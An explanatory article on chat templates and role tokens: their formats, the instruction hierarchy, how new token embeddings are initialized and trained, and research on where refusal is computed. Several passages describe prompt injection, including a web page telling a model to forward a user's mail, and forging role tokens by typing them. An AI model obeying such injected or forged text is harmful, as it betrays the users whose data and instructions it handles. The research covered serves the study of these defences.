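# Chat templates and role tokens added after pretraining

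## What a chat template is and when its role tokens enter a model

A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, into the single token sequence that a language model reads. The model must infer who wrote which words from this sequence alone, so developers mark the boundaries between messages with delimiters. Many of these delimiters first appear in training after the model has processed trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

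A token is a unit of text that a model processes or generates, typically a word or part of one. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens, each with an ID number. For each token, the model has learned vectors called embeddings. It uses the input embedding to represent the token in its context and the output embedding to score the token as a candidate for the next position. A special token is one that developers reserve for structure. Tokenizers should not produce special tokens from ordinary typed text, but some do unless the programmer turns this off.

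Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, code, books and papers. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective mix, often with extra mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. The model first learns to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then is usually trained on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the widely used Transformers software library, stresses that language models, chat-trained or not, only ever continue a sequence of tokens.

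### One conversation in three formats

*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a chat template with a system line, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a user's question about the capital of the US. An application would store this conversation as a message list with two entries, each with a role field and a content field. The template writes both entries out as a single string, the rendered text, and the tokenizer converts that string into ID numbers.

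The table shows the rendered text from start to finish in three formats. OpenAI published ChatML (Chat Markup Language) in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen models adopted it. The Llama 3 column follows Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The plain transcript is an example from Mistral AI's *Tokenization* with a system line added. S stands for a special token and T stands for ordinary text.

| Part of the sequence | ChatML | Llama 3 | Plain transcript |
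|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing (in Qwen's version) | start-of-text marker (S) | start-of-text marker (S) |
| Head of the system message | turn-opening marker (S), the word "system" (T), line break (T) | header-opening marker (S), the word "system" (T), header-closing marker (S), two line breaks (T) | the word "System" and a colon (T) |
| Content | the system line (T) | the system line (T) | the system line (T) |
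| End of the message | turn-closing marker (S), line break (T) | turn-closing marker (S) | line break (T) |
| User message | same markers, with the word "user" | same markers, with the word "user" | the word "User" and a colon (T), question (T), line break (T) |
| Cue for the reply | turn-opening marker (S), the word "assistant" (T), line break (T) | header-opening marker (S), the word "assistant" (T), header-closing marker (S), two line breaks (T) | the word "Assistant" and a colon (T) |
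| Special tokens in total | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Control tokens and ordinary text tokens have separate ranges of ID numbers. Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core Concepts") gives a vocabulary of 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 come from the statistical procedure that builds a vocabulary out of text. IDs start at zero, so 151643 to 151645 belong to three control tokens: the end-of-document marker, the turn-opening marker and the turn-closing marker. A user message in Qwen's ChatML begins with 151644, 872, 198, which are the turn-opening marker, the word "user" and a line break. In Llama 3, it begins with 128006, 882, 128007, 271. The two IDs above 128,000 are control tokens that bracket the role name, and the other two are the ordinary word "user" and a pair of line breaks.

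The cue in the table is the opening of the assistant's message, which the application's software writes. The model then writes the content and the turn-closing marker, and the software stops it there. Hugging Face warns that without the cue, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. A chat model therefore mostly reads opening markers and writes closing ones. Developers often widen this difference through loss masking, computing the training loss only on chosen tokens, usually those the assistant writes. A model trained this way gets no practice predicting the marker that opens a user's message and only uses it as context.

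### New brackets around old words

ChatML and Llama 3 have no special token for the system role or the user role, although descriptions of chat formats tend to use the term "role tokens" as if each role had one. Each format uses the same special tokens for every role, and only the ordinary word that the template puts in the header, such as "system" or "user", identifies the role.

In *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*, Raschka's compact reimplementation of the Llama 3 tokenizer, the header function looks up the two brackets in the table of special tokens but encodes the role name with the same routine as everything else. The late-learned tokens therefore mark the start of a new message, while the role name, a word the model learned in pretraining, identifies the speaker.

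Models have had more pretraining on some role names than on others. Token IDs in these vocabularies follow the order in which the building procedure merged strings of characters, and the procedure merges frequent strings first. A low ID is therefore a rough sign that a string was common in the text used to build the vocabulary, though that text need not match the pretraining text. "User" is 872 in Qwen and 882 in Llama 3. "Assistant" is 77091 in Qwen, but only with no space in front of it. After a space, as in the middle of a sentence, the same word is 17847 and has a different embedding. In the sample sequence that OpenAI prints for its gpt-oss models, "assistant" is 173781, out of roughly 200,000. The claim that role names are ordinary words with a long history is therefore accurate for "user" but somewhat overstated for "assistant".

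Using an existing word as a role name also creates a complication, because "user" in a header and "user" at the start of a line in a message are the same token with the same input embedding. The model has to use context to recognize the header by its position next to the brackets.

Other developers make the role itself a token. *Structured Thoughts Automaton* (2023), a proposal for how to program language models, lists four special tokens for the code model StarCoder. Three of them open a system, user or assistant section, and the fourth ends any section. The coding models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) have an opening and a closing assistant tag, each a single new token. In such a format, no typed word can share the role's embedding, and the model must learn what the role means entirely from training after the token first appears.

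A role token is a special token that opens or closes a message, or names its role. StarCoder's user token is one, and so are the brackets that ChatML uses for every role. A role label is the role that the template assigns to a message, however the template encodes it. ChatML encodes the label "system" as a role token followed by an ordinary word.

### When the markers first appear in training

A special token can have a row in the embedding table long before it has any data. Raschka's tokenizer fills about 250 numbers next to the Llama 3 brackets with reserved placeholders for which the format has no use yet. The Laguna developers gave their new tags random embeddings before pretraining, and those embeddings stayed unaltered until mid-training, when conversations in the new format first arrived. (What the starting values should be turns out to matter, and is a question of its own.)

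Developers disagree about when to introduce role tokens. The Laguna team introduced its tags in a mid-training stage of roughly 60 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI included example conversations in its mid-training mix but separated the messages with blank lines instead of ChatML markers, a choice it made after comparing the two in small trial runs. A base model trained this way has seen dialogues but not the chat markers. Qwen's documentation says that its base models "do not know the predefined chat template".

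Some special tokens are used from the start of pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data has an end-of-document marker after every document, so the model learns that token alongside ordinary words. Tokens needed only for conversations are added later.

Pretraining uses far more tokens than the later stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 3 7B, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training, so post-training made up about 0.7 per cent of the total. The share was about 0.03 per cent for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, from the previous generation, for which *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4.575 trillion, 34 billion and 1.6 billion tokens.

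These ratios can mislead, though. The same table counts 1.7 million post-training documents. If each held one user message and one assistant message, a marker that opens every message would occur 3.4 million times, which is plenty of training examples for one embedding. But the late stages lack variety. The word "user" appears in manuals, forum posts and program code, with many senses and many neighbouring words. The turn-opening marker appears in only one kind of document, always in the same few positions, and nearly always in conversations where every speaker behaves as their role suggests.

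### From typed transcripts to tools and channels

The plain transcript came first because a base model can already handle it. Scripts and interviews put a name and a colon before each speech, so a base model trained on enough of them will continue one. Mistral AI names two defects in this format. If a user's message contains text that looks like the transcript format, it becomes unclear to the model where the message ends. The format also has no stop signal, so the model finishes its answer and goes on to write the user's next question. Mistral AI's remedies are to build the delimiters from strings so rare that nobody would type them, and to add a special token after each assistant reply to mark its end. Ordinary text that imitates a role token or names a role, such as "User:", is a typed marker. Typed markers were once the whole format but are now mainly a nuisance and a means of attack.

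Rickard reported at the time, in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, that OpenAI published ChatML on the day it opened the ChatGPT API. The example conversation is dated 1 March 2023. Developers sent a list of messages, and OpenAI's servers converted it to ChatML. The announcement, quoted in Keshwani's published notes, said that the model still received a sequence of tokens. Microsoft, which offers the same models through Azure, told customers that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt.

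OpenAI's own description of ChatML survives in a copy by edwardzjl (2023), *openai's chat markup language*. OpenAI wrote that ChatML offers an opportunity "to mitigate and eventually solve injections" because it makes the source of each piece of text explicit. Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in a low-priority role as if it came from a higher-priority one. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling the model to forget its instructions and forward the user's mail.

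That hope faces two separate problems. The first is forgery. If an application pastes everything into one raw string, a user can type the characters of a role token, and the tokenizer may convert them into the actual token. OpenAI's document compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Software can reliably prevent forgery in a similar way, by keeping the markers separate from the text, as OpenAI's list format does, and never parsing typed characters as markers. The second problem remains even without forgery. The sentence on the web page is in the correct role and correctly delimited, but the model may still follow it. The delimiter can help here only if training has taught the model to treat words differently because of it.

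The system role had a name and a marker from the start, but it did not yet have much influence. OpenAI admitted near the end of the same document that it had so far trained on only a few system messages, so examples from the user influenced the models much more. It advised developers to try putting instructions in a user message if they failed in the system message.

Other developers used different formats. Meta's Llama 2 wrapped the user's message in one pair of tags and the system message in another. It had no name for the assistant, whose reply was whatever followed the user's closing tag. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* describes an early Mistral template that was similar. Meta switched to named headers for Llama 3, kept that conversation format for Llama 3.1, and renamed the bracketing tokens for Llama 4 while leaving the structure nearly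 unchanged. The format is arbitrary in the sense that it is set in post-training. Hugging Face shows two chat models trained from the same Mistral base model, one with tags around the user's message and the other with a marker for each speaker. Giving either model the other's format is a template mismatch, which means any difference between the template used in training and the one used when the model runs.

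Chat templates also have to accommodate tool results and visible reasoning. When a model calls a program, such as a search engine or a weather service, the template has to put the result in a message with a role. Llama 4 has a tool role, which the template writes as "ipython", the name of a Python console. Qwen3 instead puts tool results in user messages, inside a pair of tags that mark them as program output. A web page fetched by a tool therefore has the same role name as the user's own words, so the role name alone can't distinguish them. Qwen3 also places its reasoning between a pair of thinking tags within the assistant's message.

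Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, is the most elaborate of these. OpenAI documents system, developer, user, assistant and tool roles. An assistant message also has a channel, which separates the final answer from the chain of thought and from most tool calls. The seven special tokens OpenAI lists again only delimit parts of the text, such as the start of a message, the end of its header and the channel. Role and channel names are ordinary text between these tokens.

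Harmony also uses familiar labels differently. Its system message holds the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort, while the developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. The header of a tool's message has the name a programmer gave the particular function, such as a weather lookup, in the slot where other messages have "user" or "system", and the word "tool" does not appear. The model has to recognise from the form of that name that the message is the least trusted kind of text in the conversation.

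### The instruction hierarchy as an intention

According to OpenAI's Harmony documentation, the model resolves conflicting instructions by ranking roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, with tool the least trusted. This kind of ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, and it usually runs from system to developer to user to tool output.

Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea as a training target in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared language models to operating systems, which give programs different levels of privilege. A language model of the time, they argued, ran every instruction in kernel mode, the level with access to everything, regardless of who supplied it. They proposed that models should defer to the higher-privileged instruction whenever two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted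 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Wallace and colleagues' method as a three-level hierarchy, trained into GPT-3.5 with synthetic examples of conflict, and claims that no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four levels. The 2026 paper uses five levels, the same number as Harmony, and releases the code for generating the data and training the model.

The analogy also breaks down over enforcement. In an operating system, the processor and the kernel enforce privilege from outside the program, so a program cannot gain privileges simply by requesting them. In a language model, the role token, the role name, the developer's rule and the attacker's sentence all enter the same network as vectors, and nothing outside the network enforces their ranking. The hierarchy in a format's documentation describes what its developers want, and it holds only to the extent that training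 has made the role token and role name change what the network does with the rule and the attacker's sentence.

How much a model learns about who is speaking from role tokens added after pretraining is an empirical question. Researchers need to test both whether the model represents the role of a piece of text and whether it acts on that role, since it may do the first without the second. To test for the representation, they can train a role probe, a linear classifier that reads from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) which role the model represents that token as having. To test the behaviour, they can measure a role label's authority, which is how much the label changes whether the model follows or trusts a message when the words stay the same. A marker can have no authority even if it is impossible to forge.

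## How a new role token acquires its embedding

A network receives a role token as the row of numbers stored under the token's ID, not as a string of characters. When a token is added after pretraining, developers have to create that row, choose its initial values and train it. Most large models keep input and output embeddings in separate tables, so each token needs two rows. Models with tied embeddings, such as Google's first Gemma models, use a single table for both and need only one row per token.

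### Reserving a row or adding one

Some developers leave room in the vocabulary for tokens they will need later. *Gemma* (2024) describes control tokens that Google reserved in the tokenizer to mark roles and turns during later instruction tuning. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model, trained in days, whose tokenizer had the markers of five chat formats from the start, plus 49 empty slots for formats not yet chosen. A developer with no spare slots has to enlarge both tables.

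A row added after pretraining starts with whatever values the developer gives it. A reserved row has already been through pretraining, which affects its input and output sides differently, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens that barely appear in training. The model scores its whole vocabulary at every step, using every output row. A token absent from the training data is always a wrong answer, so training pushes its score down each time. The output rows of all such tokens drift in a common direction, which allows the model to give them strongly negative scores together. The model uses an input row only when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, an input row that isn't shared with the output side keeps its starting value unless the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks it towards zero.

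A reserved role token can enter chat training with an output row that the model has already learned to suppress. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes the random embeddings of its new tags as unchanged until mid-training. This can be true of the output rows only if Poolside, which built the models, froze them or excluded the tags when scoring possible next tokens.

### Why the output row can break a model

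An untrained token's input embedding has no effect unless the token appears in the input, but its output row affects every prediction as soon as it is added. The softmax gives the new token some of the probability that would otherwise go to other tokens.

Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, used names from *The Lord of the Rings* to demonstrate the problem. He added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of the smallest GPT-2 model and let the Hugging Face library fill their embedding rows with small random numbers, its default at the time. When he then asked the model to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, it produced only the new names.

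For a given stretch of text, the network computes a vector h. Each of the V old tokens has an output row e, and its raw score, or logit, is the dot product h·e. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results:

Z = exp(h·e₁) + exp(h·e₂) + … + exp(h·eᵥ)

A new token with output row n gets the probability

p(new) = exp(h·n) / (Z + exp(h·n))

and every old token's probability shrinks by the factor Z / (Z + exp(h·n)).

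If the new token's output row is all zeros, its logit is always 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the token gets probability 1/(1+Z), where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the old logits. Pretraining does not fix Z, because adding the same constant to every old logit leaves the old probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore predict text well even if all its logits are large and negative. If Z is 0.5, the new token gets 67 per cent of the probability. If Z is a million, it gets about one part in a million, which is negligible. Small random values behave much like zeros because they also give a logit near 0.

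Hewitt measured this on Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 small, some values of Z were so close to zero that he had to add a constant of 10⁻³⁰ to keep the calculation from failing. This did not happen with GPT-2 large. His best guess is that the difference is an accident of optimization.

His remedy is to set the new row to the average of all the old ones. The new token's logit is then the average of the old logits. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies: the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. This gives

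exp(h·n) ≤ Z/V

and therefore

p(new) ≤ (Z/V) / (Z + Z/V) = 1/(V+1)

Z cancels, so with 128,000 old tokens, the new one gets less than 0.001 per cent of the probability, whatever the text or the model's logits.

The guarantee holds only for the exact average, and developers often add a little noise, which Hewitt found harmless in practice. It also stops applying once the new token appears in the input, because nothing bounds how an embedding the network wasn't trained on will affect its output. A chat template puts a role token at or near the start of every conversation, so this happens almost immediately.

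A tiny starting probability doesn't slow learning either. When a token with probability p is the correct answer, a training step moves its output row towards h in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when p is close to zero. Hewitt also gave 100 words their own tokens in each of four models and trained each model for 500 steps. Starting the new tokens at the average embedding worked better than starting them at small random numbers in three of the models. The choice made no difference in GPT-2 large, the only model where no problem was predicted from Z, which is decent evidence for his explanation.

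### An average of what?

The whole-vocabulary mean is safe, but it gives the network no information about the new token. The usual alternative is the subtoken mean, in which the developer splits the new token's text with the old tokenizer and averages the embedding rows of the pieces. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses only this rule to initialize new rows when expanding a vocabulary from 65,000 entries to about 125,000. Every new entry splits into old ones, so no row needs random initialization.

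| First value | Output row at the start | Input row at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | probability 1/(1+Z), from negligible to nearly everything | identical for all new tokens |
| Small random numbers | close to the zero row | distinct but arbitrary |
| Whole-vocabulary mean | probability at most 1/(V+1) | identical for all new tokens, apart from any noise |
| Subtoken mean | probability no higher than the average of its pieces | some of what the pieces mean |

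The best measurements of the difference initialization makes come from ordinary words. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and compared more than 20 ways of initializing their embeddings. After 50 steps of further pretraining, validation loss was 5.53 with the whole-vocabulary mean (now the default in the Hugging Face library), 4.74 with the mean of only the tokens in Devanagari script, and 2.81 with the plain subtoken mean. The whole-vocabulary mean took about 320 steps to match the best method's result at 50. On a Hindi exam-style benchmark, it scored 32 per cent after 500 steps, against 57 for the best method. By step 3,500, the gap had narrowed to 56 against 63.

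The same experiments show that the input and output tables need different treatment. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. When Joshi and colleagues stretched the new input rows back to a typical length, the loss at step 50 improved slightly, to 2.75. When they stretched the output rows as well, the loss before any training jumped from 7.4 to 17.6. This jump is unsurprising given Hewitt's algebra, since a longer output row produces a more extreme logit, which the softmax exponentiates.

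A lower initial loss also doesn't guarantee faster learning. One method in the comparison, a small network that predicted the new rows, began with a loss of 12.2, worse than the Devanagari-only mean at 10.9. After 50 steps, its loss was 3.66, against 4.74 for the mean. So Hewitt's bound shows that a mean row won't severely disrupt the model at the start, but it doesn't show that the row will train quickly.

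It is less clear whether the advantage of subtoken averaging carries over to role tokens. The pieces of a Hindi word often relate to its meaning, but the name of a turn-opening marker is a programmer's abbreviation between punctuation marks, so the average of its pieces' embeddings contains little information about turns. A marker with "user" spelled out in its name would do better, since the average would include an embedding trained over trillions of tokens.

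*PyroDash* (2026) instead averages the embeddings of tokens with a similar function. It adds a control token that a small model uses to hand its work to a larger one, and starts both of the token's rows from the mean of full stops, line breaks and end-of-sequence tokens, which all occur at natural breaks in a text, plus some noise. The new embedding gets its own training stage before the small model learns to hand work over. A turn marker also sits at a break, so this looks like a better starting point for it than the letters of its name.

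Subtoken averaging can also fail silently. *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026), which adds tokens for places to a language model, reports this failure in the fine-tuning library Unsloth. The library registered the new token before splitting the token's text, so the tokenizer returned the new token itself instead of its pieces. The resulting average was therefore mostly the random embedding row that it should have replaced.

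### Random rows in two Laguna models

Poolside tried random starting values for the embedding rows of actual chat tokens in two Laguna models, XS.2 and M.1. Both are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Mid-training succeeded in XS.2, which has 33 billion parameters, but in M.1, which has 226 billion, the mismatch between the new rows and ordinary ones caused gradient spikes and left some experts dead, meaning that the router had stopped sending them tokens.

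Poolside made two changes. It set each new row to the subtoken mean, so the tag that opens the model's reasoning started as the average of the rows for the three subtokens that spell it. Then it trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 warmup steps, so the new rows adapted to the rest of the network before its weights could change. At the batch size of the mid-training stage, 100 steps would come to about 1.7 billion tokens, or 3 per cent of that stage. According to Poolside, this strategy gave the most stable training and the fewest formatting errors in tool calls from the start.

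Model size may not be the reason M.1 needed careful initialization and XS.2 didn't. The two models also differ in their attention layers, the number of ordinary layers at the bottom and their learning-rate schedule, and M.1 had already been unstable in pretraining. Poolside describes the new starting values and the warmup together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The episode does show that half a dozen bad rows among 100,352 can destabilize a very large model.

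### Which gradients reach the row

Once training starts, the updates to a token's embedding row depend on where the token appears and which tokens count towards the loss. For example, a ChatML conversation may be masked so that only the assistant's words and the marker that closes its message count.

The closing marker at the end of a reply is a prediction target. Where it is the correct next token, training moves its output row towards the hidden state h with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the marker. At the other positions counted in the loss, training pushes the row away from h with strength p. The row is therefore trained on both positions where the message ends and positions where it continues. This is ordinary next-token learning, and it works quickly because the marker's placement is so regular.

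The marker that opens a user's message is never a target. Its output row enters the loss only as a wrong answer, so training can only push the token's logit down. The strength of this push is proportional to the token's probability. If the row is initialized to the mean of the existing rows, that probability is at most 1/(V+1) before the first step, so the push is tiny. If the row is initialized to zero in a model with a small softmax normalizer Z, the push is large, and Hewitt notes that the first steps of fine-tuning then go toward reducing the new tokens' probability.

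The opening marker's input row gets its gradient less directly. The marker influences the vectors at later positions through attention, and some of those positions hold words of the assistant's reply that count towards the loss. The row's gradient is the sum of these effects over every occurrence of the marker and every counted token after it. A system message's opening marker gets gradient from every reply in the conversation because it precedes them all, while the last user message's opening marker gets it only from the last reply.

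Training changes the row only to the extent that doing so improves prediction of the assistant's reply. It does not directly train the row to represent that a user is speaking. If the reply would be just as predictable with the marker blanked out, the gradient is close to zero and the row stays near its starting value, however often the token occurs. In ordinary chat data, the position and wording of a message usually already indicate its role.

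In ChatML, every role's header opens with the same token, so that token's embedding row can encode something like "a header starts here" but not which role follows. The next token and the layers that combine the two supply the role. Training can store a role directly in an embedding row only if the format gives that role its own token, as Laguna's does for the assistant.

If the loss were computed on every token, including those in user messages, the opener would be a target too, and training would adjust its output row to predict when a new turn begins. This is easy to predict because an opener almost always follows the end of the previous message, and the gradient fades once p is near 1. In a model with tied embeddings, all these updates change the same row, so the ones that teach the model never to emit an opener also change the opener's input embedding.

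### When the embeddings stay frozen

Many people who fine-tune open models do not train the embeddings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, commonly in the attention and feed-forward layers. The embedding rows for new tokens keep their initial values unless the developer also unfreezes them.

On the input side, a model can still learn to use a new token whose embedding is frozen, because the trained matrices can learn to react to a fixed vector. Africa and Holmes (2026) show how well this works with two controls in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They used LoRA to fine-tune three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless advice about extreme sports. The whole system prompt was a single new token, and its embedding rows were frozen. In one control, the rows were copied from those for the word "thing", and in the other,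 they had a random direction and typical length.

The copied token worked as a cue. On Qwen, adding it to the prompt raised the danger of the model's advice by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the model before fine-tuning. Typing the plain word "thing" raised it by 0.47, so the network responded to the token and the word in nearly the same way, even though the token had its own ID and its own row. The random-row token had no matching word, yet typing the letter "z" alone as the system prompt still raised the danger score by 0.27 on Qwen. Across the three models, a typical random word typed as the system prompt reproduced 45 to 98 per cent of the random-row token's effect on the activations. Africa and Holmes conclude that the models had largely tied the behaviour to the prompt being one token long, rather than to the particular token.

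Starting new tokens at the whole-vocabulary mean can be worse. If two role tokens start at the exact mean and stay frozen, they have the same input vector, so no adapter can tell "system" from "user" by the token. The Hugging Face default adds random noise with a variance scaled by about 10⁻⁵, so the rows do differ, but only by roughly 0.3 per cent of the normal spread between tokens.

Freezing can do even more damage on the output side. Hewitt's bound holds for every hidden state h, including any that an adapter learns to produce. If the turn-closing marker's output row is the exact mean of the old rows and none of the output rows can change, the marker's probability can never exceed 1/(V+1), so the model cannot learn to end its turn no matter how long it trains. The default noise loosens the bound only a little.

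Freezing a new token's row at the mean of its subtokens' rows causes a milder version of the same defect. The new token's logit is then the average of the subtokens' logits, so at least one subtoken always scores as high or higher. With three different subtokens, the new token's probability can't exceed 25 per cent. Training the new rows along with the adapter avoids the problem, as does using an end marker that the base model has already learned.

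### How little is "little data"?

Tokens added after pretraining are often described as having little training data. If a model trains for three epochs on a million conversations, each with one system message, one user message and one reply, a dedicated user token occurs three million times and ChatML's shared opener nine million times. If pretraining covers 15 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000, the average vocabulary entry occurs about 117 million times, roughly 40 times as often as the user token.

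The average token frequency is a misleading standard, though, because a few very common tokens raise it. Many ordinary tokens fall far below it, and a model still handles them without difficulty. Land and Bartolo compared their measures with token counts from one epoch of training for OLMo v1.7, an open model, and found that the relationship held across ten orders of magnitude of frequency.

Recent training runs also have much more chat data than a million conversations. Laguna's pretraining covered more than 30 trillion tokens, an average of about 300 million per vocabulary entry. Its mid-training and three passes of supervised fine-tuning over about 40 billion tokens total about 180 billion. If messages averaged 1,000 tokens (an assumption, and coding agents can write much longer ones), these stages would contain 180 million messages, each with its markers, so the new tokens would not be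 rare.

Africa and Holmes show that a new token's rows need few examples when training targets them directly. In their main method, they trained the token's two rows on about 1,000 pairs of answers, one reckless and one safe, and changed nothing else in the model. Training took 2,000 steps of eight examples each. Afterwards, on nearly every task, the frozen model could tell with 93 to 100 per cent accuracy whether a text showed the trait the token stood for, or which of two texts showed more of it.

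The variety of uses seems to have mattered more. In a pilot of 96 runs on two smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained tokens with several kinds of question, which asked the model to name a behaviour, say whether a text shows it, pick the text that shows more of it, or identify the change that would remove it. Of the 18 runs with this recipe, 17 passed the test. When they used the same pairs only as requests for an answer of the named kind, 11 of 12 combinations of model, trait and loss failed. The test somewhat favours the first recipe, because it consisted of recognizing and comparing, which the questions practise directly. Still, a role token appears in the same surroundings throughout training, which looks much more like the version that failed.

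### Tokens with more history than expected

Land and Bartolo give reason to check, for each model, the usual claim that a role token did not appear in pretraining. They use the model's weights to find tokens that are likely to be under-trained. For the output table, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and measure how closely each remaining row points in the same direction as that average. For an untied input table, they measure the length of each row, since untouched rows stay short. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and count a token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1 per cent.

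Land and Bartolo found that some special tokens expected to be untrained appeared to have been seen in training. This was often true of the mask token, a placeholder from an older style of model. They suspect the cause is code repositories and guides about language models, which contain such strings as plain text, combined with tokenizers that convert the typed characters into the real token.

The same could happen to a chat marker, because many web tutorials print ChatML. If the tokenizer converts a typed marker into the special token, the opening marker's embedding will have had some training before post-training, mostly on documentation about chat formats. If the tokenizer splits the typed marker, that training goes to the fragments' embeddings instead, and initializing the new token with their average would recover a little of it. Qwen's statement that its base models do not know the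 chat template is compatible with either case, because a model can see a marker many times without learning a conversation format. More developers are also putting chat-formatted conversations into mid-training, so "after pretraining" no longer refers to a clear point in time.

Anyone with the weights can check whether a role token's embedding has been trained, but the result may depend on whether they check the input or output table. Land and Bartolo expect a control token that occurs only in inputs to look trained in the input table, because training has updated its row there. Its output row should look like an unused token's, because the token has never been the correct prediction during training. A masked role opener is such a token, so someone who checks only the output table could mistake it for an unused one.

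Being in the vocabulary from the start does not guarantee that a token gets any training. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens that Land and Bartolo tested never reached an output probability of 1 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of 2,540 fell short. Many of these tokens are fragments of programming identifiers that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the model's training text. A role token added later and trained heavily may have a better-trained embedding than thousands of these older tokens.

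### How much one row can carry

A single embedding row has a few thousand numbers and the rest of the network has billions, but a few trained vectors can steer a frozen model. Prompt tuning, a technique from 2021, trains a short run of input vectors placed before the text and leaves every other weight unchanged. Neologism learning, which Africa and Holmes build on, does something similar with a new word. John Hewitt, who wrote the 2021 note, and colleagues trained the input row of an invented word in a frozen model, then used the word in ordinary requests to steer the model's answers.

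In inoculation prompting, every training example that shows an unwanted trait follows a system prompt asking for that trait, such as an instruction to give dangerous sports advice. The model comes to associate the trait with the prompt rather than with its normal behaviour, but a user can type the same prompt later. Africa and Holmes wanted a label that users could not type, so they replaced the prompt with their trained token and deleted the token's rows before deployment.

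Before any fine-tuning on the bad examples, the English label raised the frozen model's log-odds of giving the reckless answer rather than the safe one by 4 to 14 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds by between 55 and about a million. The trained token added 0.6 to 1.6 nats on Qwen, a factor of two to five, and nothing on Gemma. It had an effect on OLMo, but so did every one-word system prompt, including "thing".

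So a frozen model could recognize the trait by the token's name almost perfectly, but it barely acted on the token when it was the only instruction. This doesn't set an upper limit on what an embedding row can do, because only one of the six training exercises asked the model to produce an answer of the named kind, and none used the bare token as a system prompt. But role tokens are in a similar position, since nobody trains their rows directly to make the model obey.

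Training a small LoRA adapter elsewhere in the network had far more effect than training the token's two rows. Africa and Holmes used the same pairs and exercises with the English label, which already had meaning, but trained an adapter of 1.4 to 2.1 million parameters instead of the roughly 10,000 in the two rows. With that adapter alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 71 to 75 per cent of a set of open questions under the typed label, up from 5 per cent or less.

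The trained token also gained a strong effect once the network had adapted to it. After LoRA fine-tuning on the bad examples, with the token's rows frozen, adding the token raised the reckless answer's advantage by 32 to 72 nats. Some of that increase reversed another effect of the same fine-tuning, which had made reckless answers 12 to 75 nats less favoured when no label was present. Because the token's rows were frozen, its added effect came entirely from changes to weights elsewhere in the model.

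This also makes the embedding table a poor guide to what a token does. OLMo's trained row never moved far from "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.80 across tasks. Yet after fine-tuning, the internal state that the token produced was further from the effect of any typed prompt in OLMo than in Qwen or Gemma. This separation was absent at the first layer that Africa and Holmes sampled and emerged between 15 and 40 per cent of the way through the network.

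## What role tokens do in a trained model and what a wrong template breaks

It is hard to tell what a role token does in a finished chat model from its embedding row, so researchers learn more by intervening. They overwrite the model's activations at the template's positions, insert a header in the middle of a reply, or end the prompt partway through the template and let the model continue. These experiments show that large parts of a model's trained behaviour depend on a few fixed tokens, so a small error in a template can do a lot of damage.

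### Refusal at the end of the template

In a chat model, each position can draw information only from itself and the positions before it. The marker that opens the user's message therefore can't hold information about the request, but the template tokens after the request can. Llama 3 has five of these, from the marker that closes the user's turn to the pair of line breaks that ends the assistant's header. They are the same in every conversation, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the last one.

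Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether refusal in safety-trained models is determined at these positions. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens, so that the positions lined up.

Leong and colleagues began with attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from others. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads its own set of weights over the earlier positions. They measured how much weight each head gave, from the last position, to the request and to the template after it. When the request was harmful, many heads gave less weight to the request and more to the template. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to "tea" when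 the request was about types of green tea, but to "assistant" when it was about bypassing plagiarism detection software.

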